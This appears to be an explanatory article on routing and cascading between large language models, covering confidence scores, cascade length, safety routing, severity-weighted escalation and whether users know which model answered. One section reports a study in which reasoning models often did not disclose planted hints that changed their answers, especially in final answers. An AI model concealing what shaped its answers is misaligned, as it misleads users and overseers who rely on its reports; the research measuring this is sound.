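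ChatGPT now selects a model mainly based on the user's plan, chosen thinking level and remaining allowance. In late November, OpenAI began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to the main chat tab (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). Free users get Luna, although OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether it is the GPT-6 or the GPT-5.6 version. The Think button makes Luna reason more but does not send the question to Sol.

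The cheapest model in a new family can be more accurate than an older default, so free users don't necessarily get worse answers than before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than the earlier Instant model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*.

### Finding the answers that need escalation

A cascade works well only if its confidence score separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has 1.

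Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a score based on how much a model's answers disagree. The system asks the small model the same question k times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

disagreement = −Σ p log p / log k

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten with different meanings score 1. If eight agree and the other two give a second answer, the score is 0.22.

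On grade-school math problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.871. Escalating by disagreement made the system up to nine points more accurate than escalating the same number of questions at random.

A similar result on artificial arithmetic problems was misleading. Pishehvar and colleagues found that counting the digits and operations in a problem worked just as well, without running any model. A company that had not tried this would have paid for repeated answers that provided no more information than the count.

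Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a small model answers 50 km/h to the average-speed question in all ten attempts, the disagreement is 0 and the user gets the wrong answer. The 8 missed errors in the earlier example would probably include many like this.

Even when a system correctly detects that the small model is wrong, escalating the question helps only if the large model can answer it. Both models usually get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. If the escalation score mainly tracks difficulty, the large model will also get many of the escalated questions wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues found this problem on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where both models lacked the knowledge to answer.

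Repeated answers also use up much of the saving. If the large model costs 12 times as much as one small-model answer, ten answers and a 30% escalation rate cost

10 + 0.30 × 12 = 13.6

which is more than the 12 it would cost to use the large model every time. In the earlier example, where the large model costs 20, the average rises from 7 to 16.

A cheaper method looks up how the models did on similar past questions. Its AUROC was 0.908 on one set of questions but 0.518, close to chance, on another. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this failure. The method worked on the first set because similarly worded questions were also similarly hard, which may not be true of other sets.

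### When a longer cascade pays off

Adding a medium-sized model between the small and the large one rarely helps. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. For each budget, he compared the best single model with the best two-model cascade and with longer cascades.

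Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. With one score, allowing up to five models lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 1.57 points. A longer cascade has more thresholds to set, and thresholds tuned on one set of questions may not suit new ones.

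Bouchard then simulated confidence scores to find out when a longer cascade would help. With an AUROC of 0.9, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks, provided the score reflected only whether the current model was right. When the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gains did not persist at the same AUROC, because the cascade escalated many questions that later models also got wrong. A developer therefore can't tell from a high AUROC alone whether a longer cascade will improve accuracy.

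### Safety on unfamiliar questions

Companies can also route for safety, by sending each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this on 393 requests from seven categories of harm, using answers from 44 models. In one test, they divided the requests at random, so the router had seen similar requests in training. In another, they held back whole categories from training.

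The table shows the share of harmful answers when the categories were new and all 44 models were available.

| Choice of model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| One model, the safest on the training categories | 11.3% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| One model, the safest on the new categories | 0.0% |

No company could make the last choice in advance without knowing how each model will handle the new requests. The gap between the two single models shows how poorly safety on familiar requests predicts safety on new ones. Across different numbers of models, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points for new categories of requests, compared with 0.3 to 3.0 points when Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random.

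The router had the same weakness. It was safer than any single model when requests were split randomly between training and testing. But when tested on new categories, it usually sent every request to the model that had been safest in training, so it typically did no better than that model alone. Its 3-point advantage in the table comes from only five rounds of testing.

A company that tests a safety router on a random sample of past requests will probably overestimate how well the router handles new kinds of requests. Holding back whole categories from training and testing the router on those gives a more realistic estimate.

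### Equal quality at lower cost

The case for routing is still strong when questions resemble those used to build the router. Pishehvar and colleagues cite an earlier system that passed a question to a larger model when several small models disagreed. That system matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model using 40% of the computation.

Conversations are harder to route than single questions. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give the example of a user who describes COVID symptoms and then asks, "what should I eat?" A router that reads only the last message would miss that this is a medical question and might send it to a model that is good enough for recipes but not for medical advice.

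Switching to a cheaper model during a conversation can also cost more than staying with an expensive one. Suppose a conversation is 50,000 tokens long and the current model has it cached. At $0.30 per million cached tokens, reading it again costs 1.5 cents. A cheaper model with nothing cached, priced at $1 per million input tokens, would cost 5 cents.

Xue and colleagues built a router that takes both the conversation and the cache into account. On real conversations with five models, it matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best competing router.

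### Escalating by severity of harm

Most routers consider only how likely an error is. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that they also consider how much harm it would do. They calculate the cost of a request as

cost = computing + retries + human review + Σ (probability of each failure × its damage)

Suppose escalation costs 20 cents and would prevent the error. A small model has a 10% chance of writing an awkward sentence that takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time to fix, an expected loss of 5 cents. It also has a 1% chance of issuing a $200 refund by mistake, an expected loss of $2. Only the refund is worth escalating, but a cascade based on confidence would be more likely to escalate the sentence.

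Some harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. Abbas and colleagues would set a maximum probability for each of these harms and reject any system that exceeds that limit, however much money the system saves.

They also show that cost per correct answer can favor a system that usually fails. Suppose one system costs 1 cent per request and answers 20% correctly, while another costs 10 cents and answers 90% correctly. The weaker system costs 5 cents per correct answer and the better one about 11. But if each correct answer is worth $1, the better system yields 80 cents per request after costs and the weaker one 19 cents.

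This is a framework rather than an experiment, and it depends on estimates that a company may not have. Serious failures are rare, so measuring their probability takes many requests. Even a rough list of requests that always go to the stronger model would catch some cases that a confidence score misses.

### Are smaller models less faithful?

Routing could also make explanations less trustworthy if small models more often leave out what influenced their answers. The best comparison is *Lie to Me*, which tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions containing hints toward wrong answers. For five of these models, the table shows how often the written reasoning disclosed a hint that had changed the answer, as judged by two methods.

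| Model | Active parameters | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 billion | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32 billion | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | 89.9% | 97.6% |

Active parameters are the parts of a model that run for each token, so their number is a better guide to running cost than the model's total size. That number explained only about 7% of the variation in disclosure across the 12 models when Claude was the judge. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the lowest active parameter counts and the second-highest disclosure.

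The smaller of the two OLMo models seems to disclose less, but the other method of judging gives the opposite result. The models are also different versions, so size isn't the only difference between them. A company can't assume that a cheaper model will be either less faithful or equally faithful.

Users may see only the final answer, where the models differed much more. In a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged it 99% of the time in its reasoning and 80% of the time in its answers. Sending a question to one of these models rather than the other could greatly change what the user learns.

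Nobody appears to have measured faithfulness in one system before and after adding a router. Scores for individual models can't replace that measurement, because a router sends each model a different mix of questions. Researchers could plant hints in a set of questions, then run the set once through the large model alone and once through the router.

### Whether users know which model answered

ChatGPT users can find out which model answered, but they may have to look for it. In August 2025, OpenAI let them see the model's name by hovering over the Regenerate button, according to The Decoder. That October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. Neither option helps users who don't suspect that the model has changed.

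A service may also switch users to another model when they reach a usage limit. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a smaller model that took over when users ran out of messages with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI left it off the model menu because it was only a fallback.

Labels also do not reliably indicate which model a user gets or how long it reasons. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive. In January 2026, it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at the "Extended" setting, and it did not restore the previous level until February 4, more than three weeks later.

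Even an accurate model name gives users little idea of how far to trust a particular answer. Knowing that the system had judged their question easy would help them more, since they could then ask for the stronger model if they disagreed.

### A missed referral rather than a hasty diagnosis

Researchers can test how saving money affects a cascade by keeping both models the same and changing only the threshold for escalating a question. If the large model is better, fewer escalations will usually mean more errors. But the small model knows less as well as using less computation, so it may get a question wrong because it never learned the relevant fact. A cascade that doesn't escalate such a question is like a junior doctor who doesn't refer a patient to a specialist.

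A cascade escalates the questions that the small model answers with low confidence, so the errors that go unchecked tend to be answers it gave confidently. This resembles premature closure by the system as a whole, which accepts a first answer without a second opinion. But a confident answer isn't always the obvious one, and none of these studies tested whether a planted misleading clue would make the small model confident enough to avoid escalation.

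The small model's written reasoning normally doesn't show that the system skipped the larger model, because that decision happens outside the small model. The company could show users the confidence score, which would help them spot errors the small model makes only some of the time but could falsely reassure them about errors it makes every time.
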